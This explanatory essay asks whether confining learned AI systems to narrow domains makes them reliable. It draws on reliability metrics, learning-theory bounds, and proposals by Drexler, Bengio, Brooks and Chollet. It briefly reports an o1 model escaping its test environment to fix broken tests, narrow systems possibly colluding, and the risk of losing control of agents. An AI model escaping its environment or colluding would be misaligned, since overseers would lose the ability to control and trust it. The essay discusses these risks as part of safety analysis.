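# Does restricting the domain make learned AI systems reliable, and can narrow competence be separated from general intelligence?

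## Narrow and general systems, domains and reliability

Domain restriction means confining an AI system to a fixed job, such as playing one board game, driving in one city or handling one airline's bookings. Many engineers and some AI safety researchers hold that this makes a system reliable. Many of them also hold that a confined system can be extremely good at its job without being generally intelligent. If both claims are true, people could get much of what they want from AI by using systems that each do one job. Both claims depend on terms that people use in different senses, especially "domain" and "reliable".

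### Learning by prediction

Engineers train a learned system on examples instead of writing out its rule for turning inputs into outputs. They start with a neural network, a long formula full of adjustable numbers, and collect examples that pair inputs with the outputs they want. A training program feeds the network an input, compares its output with the right one, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the network's outputs fit the examples. The engineers then usually stop adjusting the numbers and run the network on new inputs.

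A language model learns from stretches of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat leading professionals at the board game Go, learned from the moves in professional games and then improved by playing against itself, which is called self-play. AlphaGo is a learned agent, a system that chooses actions by a rule it acquired from data or practice.

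Training corrects the network only on the training examples. The trained network tends to answer well when an input resembles those examples. It still produces an answer when an input does not, but training does not ensure that the answer is good. Much of the dispute over domain restriction concerns whether engineers can keep inputs unlike the training examples away from the system.

### Degrees of generality

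A narrow system is competent in only one domain. A general system is competent across many unrelated domains, including some for which nobody specifically trained it. Many systems fall in between. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) treat generality as a matter of degree, with six levels, and place four systems on the scale.

| Level | What the system can do | Systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place there |
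|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | none |
| G.1 | One specific task, with no transfer even to closely related domains | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks with a common structure | Waymo's driverless car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that draw on different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Most domains of human cognitive work | none |
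| G.5 | Every human cognitive task | none |

A narrow system sits at G.1 or G.2 on this scale, and "general" becomes the better word at roughly G.3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel placed the systems by their own judgement, and the levels have no numerical thresholds, so the scale cannot settle whether today's much stronger language models have reached G.4. They separate breadth from difficulty by also grading how complex a system's goals are. The driverless car, which must plan a route, avoid obstacles and obey traffic law at once, scores higher on goal complexity than ChatGPT-3.5, although its range is narrower.

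A board game is easy to count as one domain because its rules define what belongs to it. Physical work has at least some natural boundaries. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports an argument that agents trained at one spatial scale fail at another, so that skill at surgical suturing would not carry over to planning a city. Language has few such boundaries. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service test, one language model plays the customer and another plays the shop's agent. One simulated customer, described as in debt and sad today, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both figures. Her request falls within one domain, online retail, if domains are defined by job, but it spans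 several if they are defined by ability, including arithmetic, rule-following and reading an indirect request. Whether an agent that handles her request well counts as narrow therefore depends on which definition is used.

From the other side, Kriuk (2026) argues that even the broadest language models are narrow. The self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* calls them "broader narrow intelligence" because a large network keeps the same internal structure whatever the problem, and because people still have to choose its prompts and settings. But Kriuk grants that such models cover an enormous range of tasks, and the definition above uses "general" to mean range, so the objection is about how the models came by that range.

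### Three places to put the restriction

Engineers can restrict a system by limiting its training data, the inputs and actions they allow, or the conditions in which they use it. A system may have one of these limits without the others.

AlphaGo shows the limit on training data. It learned from games of Go and from nothing else.

The airline agent in *τ-bench* is limited in its actions but not in its training data. It can talk to the customer and call 13 software tools, six of which change the booking database, and it works under a written policy covering matters such as refunds, baggage and cabin classes. The models that Yao and colleagues tested in this role, including GPT-4o, were general-purpose language models. The software enforces only some of the policy's rules. If the agent tries to charge a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the software rejects the charge. But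 the baggage rules exist only as text in the policy, and the agent itself enters the number of bags to be paid for, so an agent that misreads the policy can enter the wrong number.

Driverless cars are an example of limiting the conditions in which a system is used. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale of driving automation, in which a vehicle at level 5, the top level, drives itself under all conditions. A level 4 vehicle also needs no human driver, but only under specific conditions. Operating conditions are the stated places, weather, users and circumstances in which a system may run. Engineers of driverless cars call them the "operational design domain". A company that keeps its cars off the road in heavy snow restricts the conditions of use without changing the software.

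### Domain and distribution

A system's domain is the set of inputs, actions and goals it is permitted or expected to handle. The distribution is how often each input in that set occurs. The distribution can change while the domain stays fixed, and overlooking this causes much confusion.

Distribution shift, a difference between the distribution in training and the distribution in use, can occur even inside a perfectly closed domain such as Go. Every legal position belongs to the domain, but the game has more possible variations than the universe has atoms, so a program that learns by self-play meets only a tiny fraction of them. That fraction is also unrepresentative, because each side mostly plays the moves that its current network rates highly. Positions that arise only after moves no such program would choose appear rarely or never in training. An opponent can still steer towards them,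 and researchers have beaten strong Go programs in roughly this way. The rules and the board are the same in training and in the match, but the frequencies of positions differ.

A shift can change a system's score even if the system does nothing differently. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give an example with two tasks. An agent succeeds on one task, call it A, in 20% of attempts, and on another, B, in 80%. If A makes up three quarters of the requests and B one quarter, the average success rate is

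0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35.

Swapping the proportions, so that B makes up three quarters, raises the average to 0.65. The agent and domain are the same, but the score has nearly doubled because customers ask for different things. Milletarì and Kundu note that repeating the test makes the estimate for the chosen tasks more precise but cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

### Reliability and average accuracy

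Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time, and each attempt is independent. Its chance of succeeding twice in a row is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. To have a 90% chance of succeeding all eight times, it would need a success rate of about 98.7% on each attempt.

Yao and colleagues introduced this all-attempts measure for language-model agents because a business serving many customers needs an agent to handle the same request correctly every time. For one task with success probability *p*, the chance of *k* successes in *k* independent attempts is *p* to the power *k*. For a collection of tasks, the measure is the average of these per-task chances, not the average success rate raised to the power *k*. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth has the same 90% average as the agent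 above, but it gets all eight attempts right on 90% of the tasks, not 43%.

In current systems, the success rate on single runs can differ greatly from the rate of succeeding every time over repeated runs. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of language models on auditing work, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 69% of single runs and in all eight runs on 44% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded in all eight runs on only about 5% of them, so its failures must cluster on particular tasks. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both succeeded in 29% of single runs, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in all eight runs on 16% of the tasks and Kimi K3 on almost none. Rankings can also change. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test on business workflows, GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts and second on succeeding in all of 20.

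Failures that cluster in certain tasks are easier to manage, because engineers can identify those tasks and send them to a person. They can't do this if an agent fails on a different tenth of its work each day. So besides having a high average success rate, a reliable agent must succeed consistently, cope with small changes in conditions, fail predictably, and do limited harm when it fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) drew these four dimensions from the practice of aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other fields where failures can kill people.

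*Consistency* is getting the same result from the same request. An agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and refuses it on the other two is inconsistent. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency of outcome on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate on that task. The score is 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, so it can't replace a measure of accuracy.

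*Robustness* is a system's ability to keep working when conditions change in ways that should not matter. For example, a customer might write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", or a database might start returning dates in another format.

*Predictability* means knowing in advance when the system is likely to fail. If an agent reports 90% confidence but is right 55% of the time, users can't rely on its confidence to decide which answers to check. If it reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time, its confidence matches its accuracy overall but still doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong.

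*Limited harm* concerns how bad the failures are. Two file-management agents may each complete 80% of their tasks, but one sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder while the other sometimes deletes it permanently. Rabanser and colleagues leave this dimension out of their overall score because an average would hide the catastrophic damage done by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes such damage the other 1%.

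Capability and reliability need separate terms because two systems with equal accuracy below 100% can differ greatly in reliability, as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do. At 100% accuracy, a system is also consistent, as Rabanser and colleagues concede. A system of modest ability can also be highly reliable within a limited range of work, which matters more for domain restriction.

Rabanser and colleagues compare their definition of reliability with an older, stricter one from engineering, which treats reliability as a single probability that a system will do its job for a stated length of time, under stated conditions, without failing. Computing this probability requires knowing what counts as a failure, how often each kind of demand arrives, and what the operating conditions are. Rabanser and colleagues argue that all three are still undefined for language-model agents, since an agent may meet web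 pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed when designing it. Restricting the domain can fix the operating conditions and narrow what counts as failure, but the frequency of each kind of demand must still be measured and can change over time.

### Average and worst case

Average performance weights each input by how often it occurs. Worst-case performance is how well a system does on the inputs that are hardest for it, including those chosen by an opponent. In Milletarì and Kundu's example, the average moved between 35% and 65% as the mix of tasks changed, but the worst case stayed at 20% because task A was always in the domain. A system that fails on one input in a million has a very high average, but an opponent who can find that input and supply it at will may beat the system every time. The four dimensions do not fully cover this situation, because Rabanser and colleagues measured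 behaviour under ordinary variation and accidental faults but not under deliberate attacks.

Removing task A from the domain raises worst-case performance from 20% to 80%. More generally, removing inputs from a fixed system's domain can never lower its worst-case performance, since the hardest input is either removed or kept. But this holds only if the system stays the same. Training a new network on less data produces a different network with its own hard inputs. The removed inputs also have to stay out, which a written instruction alone cannot ensure. And the hardest input may be one that the job requires. In Go, for example, removing any legal position from the domain changes the game.

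## The case for restricting the domain and the case against it

The argument for domain restriction has four premises.

1. A learned system does well on inputs that resemble its training examples.
2. Engineers can fix a domain so that the inputs in use go on resembling those in training.
3. The system stays inside that domain, or someone or something notices when it leaves.
4. A system can have all the competence its job needs without having general competence.

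If the first three are true, a confined system is reliable. If the fourth is also true, nobody has to build a general system to get that reliability.

A machine that grades apples on a packing line from photographs illustrates the four premises. Premise 1 holds if the machine grades well whenever the photographs are like those it learned from. Premise 2 holds if the packing house can keep the photographs that way by using the same camera, lighting and variety of apple. Premise 3 holds if the machine, or a worker beside the belt, detects when a pear comes down the line. Premise 4 holds if the machine can grade apples without having learned anything about orchards, customers or pears.

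Fixing the domain is not enough to guarantee premise 2, because the distribution of inputs can shift within the domain. The packing house can control what gets onto the belt, but not how often each kind of apple arrives. After a hailstorm, most of the crop may have small pits of a kind that appeared in one in a thousand training photographs.

### Reasons to restrict

In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that engineers should limit the situations an AI system can encounter and control where people use it. He contrasts chess with driving. Claude Shannon outlined a chess program in 1950, and after decades of work IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in the 1990s. Chess programs improved by searching through more and more moves, without anyone handling special cases one at a time. Brooks thinks this was possible because chess is a closed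 world, in which no unexpected piece can turn up on the board. Roads are an open world, where a car can encounter tornadoes, tumbleweeds and sheets of styrofoam. Without limits on the system's surroundings, he argues, engineers face a "long tail" of rare situations and will spend decades finding and fixing the problems they cause.

Working through the long tail of rare road events is slow because each fix removes very little of it. Suppose there are a million kinds of rare event, and each happens once in a billion miles. A car then meets some rare event about every 1,000 miles. A fleet that drives a million miles meets about 1,000 of them, nearly all of different kinds. If engineers teach the car to handle every one, about 999,000 kinds remain, and the rate of unfamiliar events falls by only about a tenth of one percent.

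In *Artificial Intelligence, Science and the Limits of Knowledge*, Erik Larson (2025) extends the claim to the whole field. He argues that AI succeeds when people narrow a problem by making it specific, discarding most possibilities and fixing in advance how the machine will represent the rest. He includes language models because they turn everything into tokens (words or pieces of words) and always run the same prediction procedure. On this view, asking for a general system means asking engineers to remove the constraints that made earlier systems work. The argument fits chess and Go well, but it gives much less support for restricting a language model, because people can write about anything in tokens. Premises 1 to 3 are about inputs, and the fixed procedure doesn't limit those.

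The oldest evidence for premise 4 comes from expert systems, which *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes as programs that solve problems by applying substantial knowledge of specific areas. People wrote the rules by hand, so these were not learned systems, but they show how much specialised knowledge can achieve. Dendral, built at Stanford, worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) reports how Dendral handled a molecule of 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom. The limits of three-dimensional space left 42,867,912 possible structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut these to about 14.7 million. Rules of thumb for one kind of measurement, and then the first principles of chemistry, reduced the number to about 1.07 million. Rules for reading a second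 kind of measurement left a single structure.

All of that knowledge was chemistry. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that many useful jobs are narrow enough for 50 to 1,000 if-then rules to bring a program to the level of a typical practitioner. General methods with more computing power may eventually overtake this kind of expertise, as Richard Sutton argues in "The Bitter Lesson", but premise 4 requires only that the expertise be good enough for the job.

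### Many bounded services in place of one general agent

A narrow program does one job. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) asks how people could automate nearly every job without building a general agent.

He starts with services, which perform bounded tasks. A translation service, for example, takes in a text, returns a translation and is then done. Engineers build the translator in a separate development process, so the finished product contains no machinery for redesigning itself. Because it doesn't change, they can test it at length before release.

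Drexler then treats development itself as a set of tasks: interpreting what a client wants, suggesting a design, asking for clarification, building and testing the system, and monitoring it in use. People do most of this work now, but if AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can gradually automate these as well, and each becomes another service. Clients with new needs can then use the development services to produce more bounded services. As these accumulate, together they come to cover almost every task, although no single service does. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. He argues that a general agent would add little, because clients could already get whatever they would want it for.

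Drexler limits what each service does much more tightly than what it knows. His ideal translator might draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history, geophysics and engineering, all of which would improve its translations. Training that rewards both quality and efficiency would focus its computation on translating, because any other computation would be wasted. If he is right, people can have bounded systems without general agents. That is a weaker claim than premise 4, under which a system could do without the general competence altogether.

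Drexler also says that his model brings "ample risks". The services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and he leaves for further study the conditions under which agent-like behaviour would not emerge from them. Premise 2 is a further difficulty. When one service passes its output to another, upgrading the first may change the distribution of inputs the second receives, even if nobody has changed the second service or widened its domain.

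### Narrow systems made by a general one

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, want restriction for a different reason, which is that people could lose control of a powerful AI agent. They argue that an agent is dangerous in this way only if it has intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals, and that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. A narrow system has limited intelligence in this sense because it knows only about its own domain.

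Their main proposal is a general system without goals, which they call Scientist AI. One part generates theories that would explain the available data, and another uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. They suggest two ways it could help engineers make narrow systems. It could generate artificial training examples for a single domain, or engineers could distill it, which means training a smaller network to reproduce its outputs. The narrow system would inherit some of the general system's ability to handle new cases but would know only about the relevant field. Engineers could then limit its actions to that field, such as driving a car or running a drug-discovery robot, and use Scientist AI to block any proposed action that seemed too likely to cause harm.

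Go shows why generated examples might be enough. Bengio and colleagues point out that the rules fit on one page of code, but playing well takes a large network. AlphaGo surpassed human level by training on games that a computer generated from the rules. They hope compact scientific theories could serve as the rules in other fields. This is still a research plan, and when they published it, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on single-domain theories, with networks far smaller than the leading models. Distillation may also carry over more than its designers want, since narrow skills have proved hard to separate cleanly from general networks.

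Bengio and colleagues mostly have limited harm in mind when they discuss safety. A driving system that can't write software or deceive its operators is unlikely to escape human control, but it can still hit a cyclist. They don't claim that narrowness removes all danger, and they mention that narrow systems might collude with one another. Their plan would also use general competence to build the narrow system, even if the finished product had none. This is compatible with premise 4 as a claim about products, but it doesn't support the hope that the world could do without general systems.

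### What a narrow system does not know

Lenat and Feigenbaum valued specialised knowledge, but they also described how programs that relied on it failed. An expert system performs well within the limits of its knowledge, but its performance drops steeply beyond them. They imagine a program for diagnosing skin diseases that is given the details of a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body. The program might diagnose the car with measles. Its rules about skin could all be correct, but it lacks the knowledge that cars don't catch diseases, which no dermatologist would think to write down.

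People fail more gently because they have other knowledge to fall back on. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit can try the general principles of electronics, then experience with the same manufacturer's other products, and then an analogy with leaks in water pipes or switching the circuit off and on. Lenat and Feigenbaum's Breadth Hypothesis is that intelligent performance often requires falling back on more general knowledge or drawing analogies from distant fields. They called it a hypothesis because they had less hard evidence for it than for the value of specialised knowledge.

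If the hypothesis is right, premise 3 conflicts with premise 4. The skin program needed knowledge from outside its field to notice that a car didn't belong in it. Designers can sometimes get round this problem with a simple check. A form that asked for the patient's species would have stopped the car, and a scale under the packing line can reject a melon without any information about melons. But such a check works only if the designer foresaw that kind of input, and Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, had already named unforeseen problems as a major limitation of large software in general. Refusing must also be safe. A clinic can pass an odd case to a doctor, but a self-driving car at 60 miles an hour has to respond to an object it can't identify.

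In some domains, even ordinary cases require broad knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum's example was the lead story in the Wall Street Journal of April 7, 1987, which used many metaphors to describe a legal dispute between two oil companies: one company lost a battle, the Supreme Court dismantled its protection, and a crippling bond pushed it to the brink. They thought a writer could assume that readers share many hundreds of thousands of facts, and perhaps a few million. People who write to an airline use the same kind of language. Today's language models have learned much of this shared knowledge from text, and this breadth makes them unlikely to diagnose a car with measles. An airline agent built on such a model is a general system in a narrow job, so its breadth may help with premise 3, but its success is not evidence for premise 4.

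Brooks finds a similar difficulty in driving, where he says the fixes for rare cases are "AI-complete", which roughly means that each fix requires a more powerful AI system than the one it fixes. When human drivers meet something strange, they use abilities that have nothing to do with driving to work out what to do. A car without those abilities needs separate training for every kind of event, and in the example above there were a million kinds. Brooks sees this as a reason to build the box, but it also limits what a box can achieve. A company can keep its cars parked during a blizzard, but it can't write a rule that keeps plastic bags off the road.

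Brooks observes that a person usually handles what the system can't. The user of a search engine picks the useful result from a list, and the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner picks it up by the handle when it gets stuck. He also claims that remote staff were helping San Francisco's driverless cars every couple of minutes, and that one online seller's checkout-free shops used an hour or more of remote work for every customer. Arrangements like these can satisfy premise 3, but the general intelligence then comes from the staff, who are partly responsible for the system's record in service.

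### Pressure to loosen the limits

Even if a restriction works, the system's owner may have reasons to relax it. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents that act for themselves will be more intelligent, efficient and valuable than tools that only classify, predict or advise and leave people to approve and carry out every action. If so, a company that insists on human approval would act more slowly and have a weaker system than a competitor that doesn't.

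A system can be an agent without being general. AlphaGo chooses its own moves but can only play Go. So Branwen's argument bears mainly on limits to a system's actions, and through them on premises 2 and 3. Suppose an airline has an agent that drafts refunds for a clerk to approve. The airline may later let it issue the refunds, then book hotels for stranded passengers, then search the web for rooms. Each change is convenient but adds inputs that the original tests did not cover.

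Drexler expects the incentives to favor bounded services instead. If developers could build a risky general agent, he argues, they could more easily use similar technology to build services that give clients the same results. So far, companies have behaved more as Branwen predicted, and Bengio and colleagues describe the leading ones as increasingly focused on generalist agents. This is evidence about what companies expect to sell, but it doesn't show that bounded services would have served customers worse. Branwen's claim that tools must be less intelligent is also open to doubt, because language models get much of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text, before anyone trains them to act.

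A system may also leave its domain without its owner deciding that it should. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This counts against the first half of premise 3, though the second half held, at least in this case, because people noticed.

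### Skill and intelligence

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, distinguishes skill from intelligence, which helps explain how a system can be both expert and brittle. Skill is how well a system performs a task. Intelligence, as Chollet defines it, is how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience, and how far the tasks require it to go beyond both.

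Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same level of skill at a new board game, one after 1,000 practice games and the other after ten million. By Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent, at least as far as this game shows, because it needed one ten-thousandth of the experience. Someone who saw only their matches could not tell which program had needed less practice.

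Chollet therefore argues that, with unlimited data or unlimited built-in knowledge, engineers can produce high skill at any number of tasks in a system with almost no ability to generalise. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on his work, agrees that training data and prior knowledge can inflate performance at chess or Go. It doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skill, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. That doubt does not affect the argument that data and built-in knowledge can produce skill without much ability to generalise.

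This supports premise 4. If enough examples can make a system excellent at one task, its excellence doesn't prove that it has general intelligence, and its designers may not need to give it any. Drexler similarly separates learning from competence. He argues that even a perfectly general learning method would have to learn each skill, and that limits on time and data would stop it from learning them all. But the support for premise 4 depends on the supply of examples. A computer can keep generating games of Go from the rules for as long as it runs. Nobody can produce rare road events, such as tornadoes, on demand, so it is much harder to train a driverless car to handle them.

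Chollet's distinction does not support premises 2 and 3 in the same way. The inputs can change with customers, weather and opponents, and the system's skill has no influence over most of them. A system can also be skilled at a task without being able to recognise when the task has changed. Suppose the organisers of the board game enlarge the board by two rows. The program that learned from 1,000 games may adapt after a few hundred more. The other may need millions, and until then it will keep choosing moves that suited the old board. Premises 2 and 3 therefore matter more when skill comes from large amounts of data, because the system has little else to rely on when they fail.

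### Evidence for each premise

The premises can fail separately, so evidence about one can't settle the whole argument. A Go program that loses to a strange strategy counts against premise 2, because the inputs changed even though the rules kept the domain closed. It doesn't count against premise 4, because the program became strong without learning anything except Go.

| Premise | Evidence that tests it | What would count against it |
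|---|---|---|
| 1. Good performance on inputs like those in training | Theorems about learning from examples; tests of weather, protein and hospital models on familiar and unfamiliar cases | Frequent errors on inputs that closely resemble the training examples |
| 2. A fixed domain keeps inputs alike | Attacks on Go programs; hospital models moved to new hospitals; driverless taxis under stated operating conditions | Failures on permitted inputs that were rare or absent in training |
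| 3. The system stays inside, or someone notices | Records of driverless taxis and medical screening tools in service; trials of language-model agents confined to one job | Departures that neither the system nor its operators catch in time |
| 4. Competence without general competence | Theorems about what a capable agent must learn; attempts to build narrow models; narrow and general systems compared on the same tasks | Jobs that a system can do well only after acquiring broad abilities |

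## What learning theory guarantees inside a domain

Premise 1, that a learned system does well on inputs that resemble its training examples, has a mathematical counterpart with a short proof. The theorem requires the inputs in use to come from the same distribution as the training examples, which is a stricter condition than resemblance. It guarantees only a low overall error rate, so a system can satisfy it and still fail every time on some familiar kind of input.

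### How many examples are enough

Suppose the apples on the packing line can have 20 kinds of blemish, each apple has at most one, and the packing house has a fixed standard for which kinds it accepts. A candidate rule for the grading machine is then a list of the kinds it rejects. The machine always accepts apples without a blemish. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible rules, and exactly one matches the house standard.

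The training program receives apples that an inspector has already graded and picks any setting that agrees with the inspector on all of them. At least one setting always does, because the perfect one is among the candidates. But the program may pick another that happens to fit. The theorem limits how bad that choice can be. With *H* candidate rules, one of them perfect, the chosen rule has an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − η, provided the number of examples *n* satisfies

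*n* ≥ (ln *H* + ln(1/η)) / ε.

Suppose ε and η are both 0.01 for the apple grader. The natural logarithm of 2²⁰ is 13.86 and that of 100 is 4.61, so *n* must be at least (13.86 + 4.61) / 0.01, or about 1,850. After 1,850 graded apples, the packing house can be 99% sure that its machine misgrades fewer than 1% of apples.

*COS 511* (Schapire and Mittal, 2013), notes from a Princeton course on machine learning theory, proves this in a few lines. A bad setting misgrades more than 1% of apples, so the chance that it agrees with the inspector on a random apple is below 0.99. The chance that it agrees on all of 1,850 independently chosen apples is therefore below 0.99¹⁸⁵⁰, or less than one in 100 million. There are at most about a million bad settings, and the chance that at least one of them agrees on all 1,850 apples is no more than the sum of their separate chances, about 0.9%. If none of them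 does, the program must pick a good setting.

The sum is necessary because the training program chooses its rule after seeing the apples, from among the rules that fitted them. If one rule were fixed in advance, ln *H* would be zero and 461 apples would be enough. Schapire and Mittal go through the mistaken proof that skips the sum and show that it fails because agreement with the examples is not independent evidence about a rule that the program selected for agreeing with them.

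The formula shows roughly how the number of graded apples needed depends on how narrow the job is. With ten kinds of blemish instead of 20, the machine needs about 1,150. With 40 kinds, and a trillion candidate rules, it needs about 3,230. Lowering the error rate takes many more apples. Getting the 20-switch machine below one error in a thousand takes about 18,500, and getting it below one in a million takes 18.5 million. Restricting the domain therefore reduces the number of apples needed, but does little to offset the increase required to make errors rare.

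Many useful sets of rules are infinite. For instance, a machine that rejects apples below a certain weight could use any number as the cut-off. But on *n* apples of different weights, these cut-offs produce only *n* + 1 different gradings. Schapire and Mittal explain that a count of this kind can replace *H*, and that learning still works if the count grows like a fixed power of *n* rather than doubling with each extra example.

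For neural networks, the formula overestimates how many examples are needed. A small network with a million adjustable numbers, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so the formula requires about 2.2 billion examples to guarantee 1% error. Engineers often get good results with far fewer, so that number is sufficient but not necessary, and the formula doesn't explain why large networks work as well as they do. It is still useful here because it shows what a guarantee has to assume.

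The assumption that a perfect rule exists often fails. Two apples can look identical in a photograph although one is rotten at the core. No rule based only on photographs can grade both correctly, and more examples can only bring the machine close to the best available rule. The packing house would need a different sensor, because narrowing the range of apples would not make the rot visible.

### Average error and rare inputs

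The 1% in the guarantee is an average over the distribution. Suppose one apple in a thousand has hail pits, which the house standard rejects. A training set of 1,850 apples has about a 16% chance of including none of them. Both positions of the hail switch then fit the examples equally well, and the program may leave it off. The resulting machine passes every hail-pitted apple but misgrades only 0.1% of the crop, which is well within the 1% the guarantee allows.

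Then a hailstorm leaves pits on 60% of the apples. The domain is the same, but the machine now misgrades 60% of the crop.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much error a change of this sort can cause. By "domain" they mean a distribution together with the correct answers, so their "different domains" include two seasons on the same packing line. Leaving aside a margin for sampling, their result is

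new error ≤ old error + distance between the distributions + best joint error.

The *old error* is the rule's error rate on the distribution that produced its training examples. The sample-size theorem bounds this error. Restricting the domain can lower it by simplifying the task, as it did when the grader had ten switches.

The *distance* between the old season and the new one is the largest change in how often two rules disagree, over all pairs of rules the machine could have learned. Two settings that differ only in the hail switch disagree on 0.1% of apples before the storm and 60% after it, a change of 59.9 percentage points. If the rest of the crop keeps its old proportions, no other pair changes by more. A difference between the seasons that could not affect the grading does not count. For example, a new belt of another colour would not increase the distance, because none of the 20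 switches depends on the belt.

Fixing the camera, the lighting and the variety of apple keeps this term down, but the packing house can't fix the weather.

The *best joint error* is the lowest sum of old and new error rates that a single rule can achieve. It is zero in the hail example because the house standard grades both seasons correctly. The bound is therefore 0.1% + 59.9% + 0 = 60%, which equals the machine's actual error rate.

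This last term becomes large when the right answers change. Suppose 30% of apples have rough brown skin, which one buyer rejects and the next accepts. Both buyers see the same apples, so the distance is zero, but every rule is wrong about the rough ones for one buyer or the other, so the best joint error is 30%. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when this term is large, no one can expect to find a good rule for the new conditions by training only on the old ones. Restricting the domain is very effective here, because a packing house that serves one buyer under one written standard keeps the term near zero.

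A system's error can be far below the bound. If the training program had happened to turn the hail switch on, the storm would not have changed the machine's accuracy, even though the distance would have been just as large.

### Detecting a change without knowing the right answers

Engineers can estimate the distance from ungraded photographs, which matters for premise 3, that someone or something notices when the system leaves its domain. They label last season's photographs 0 and this season's 1, then train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier separates them easily, the two distributions are far apart, and if it does no better than guessing, they are close, at least in the ways that this kind of classifier can detect.

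Turning this estimate into a guarantee takes a great many photographs, because Ben-David and colleagues add a margin in case the samples are unrepresentative. For the 20-switch rules, at 99% confidence, that margin is about 80 percentage points with 10,000 photographs from each season and still about ten points with a million from each. In practice the classifier is more useful as a warning. If it separates the two seasons because of hail pits, the packing house has reason to stop and check, even if nobody can reliably estimate the resulting error.

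The alarm cannot detect a change in the right answers. If the new buyer accepts rough skin, the photographs look the same as before, and only someone who knows the buyer's standard will notice the errors.

### When the system's own actions change its inputs

A learned agent can cause a distribution shift by itself because it influences its next input, whereas an apple grader doesn't affect which apple comes next.

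An agent can learn to drive through behaviour cloning, in which engineers record what a teacher sees and does, then train the agent to predict the teacher's action from the view. A good teacher stays near the middle of the road, so nearly all the recorded views are from there. If the agent makes a small steering error and drifts towards the edge, it has a view that the teacher never had, and nothing in its training shows how to get back. It may then make a second error, which takes it further out.

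Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much these errors can compound. Let the task last *T* steps, let each wrong step cost at most 1, and let ε be the agent's average rate of error per step on the states its teacher visits. Until the agent first departs from the teacher's action, it is still in those states, so its chances of making a first mistake at each step add up to at most *T*ε. In the worst case it never recovers and gets every remaining step wrong, which costs at most *T*. Multiplying the two gives

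extra cost ≤ *T* × *T*ε = *T*²ε.

With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the bound is 10 wrong steps. If errors did not compound, the agent would average 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 wrong steps. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound but only doubles this average.

The worst case does occur in some tasks. Suppose that, on the states the teacher visits, the agent errs only on the first of 100 steps, 10% of the time, and that a wrong first step ruins the other 99. Its average error per step on those states is still 0.001, but it loses 10 steps per attempt on average. If the errors are spread evenly over the task, the expected loss is about 5 steps, because later mistakes ruin fewer steps.

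Here the distribution can change even though the domain is fixed and there is no hailstorm or opponent. The edge of the road was always part of the domain, but the training examples left it out because the teacher drove well enough to stay away from it.

Shorter tasks lower the bound. Suppose engineers divide the 100-step job into ten jobs of ten steps, and someone returns the agent to an ordinary state before each one. The bound for each short job is 10² × 0.001 = 0.1, so the total for all ten is 1, down from 10. Drexler's bounded services, which finish one task and stop, have this advantage only if there is a reset between tasks. If each job starts from whatever state the last one left behind, errors keep compounding from one job to the next.

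### Training on the agent's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The agent first learns from the teacher's runs. It then performs the task itself, and the teacher records the correct action for every state the agent reaches. Engineers add these records to the earlier data, retrain the agent on everything, and repeat. If a driving agent drifts to the edge of the road, for example, the next round of training includes that position and how the teacher would steer back from it.

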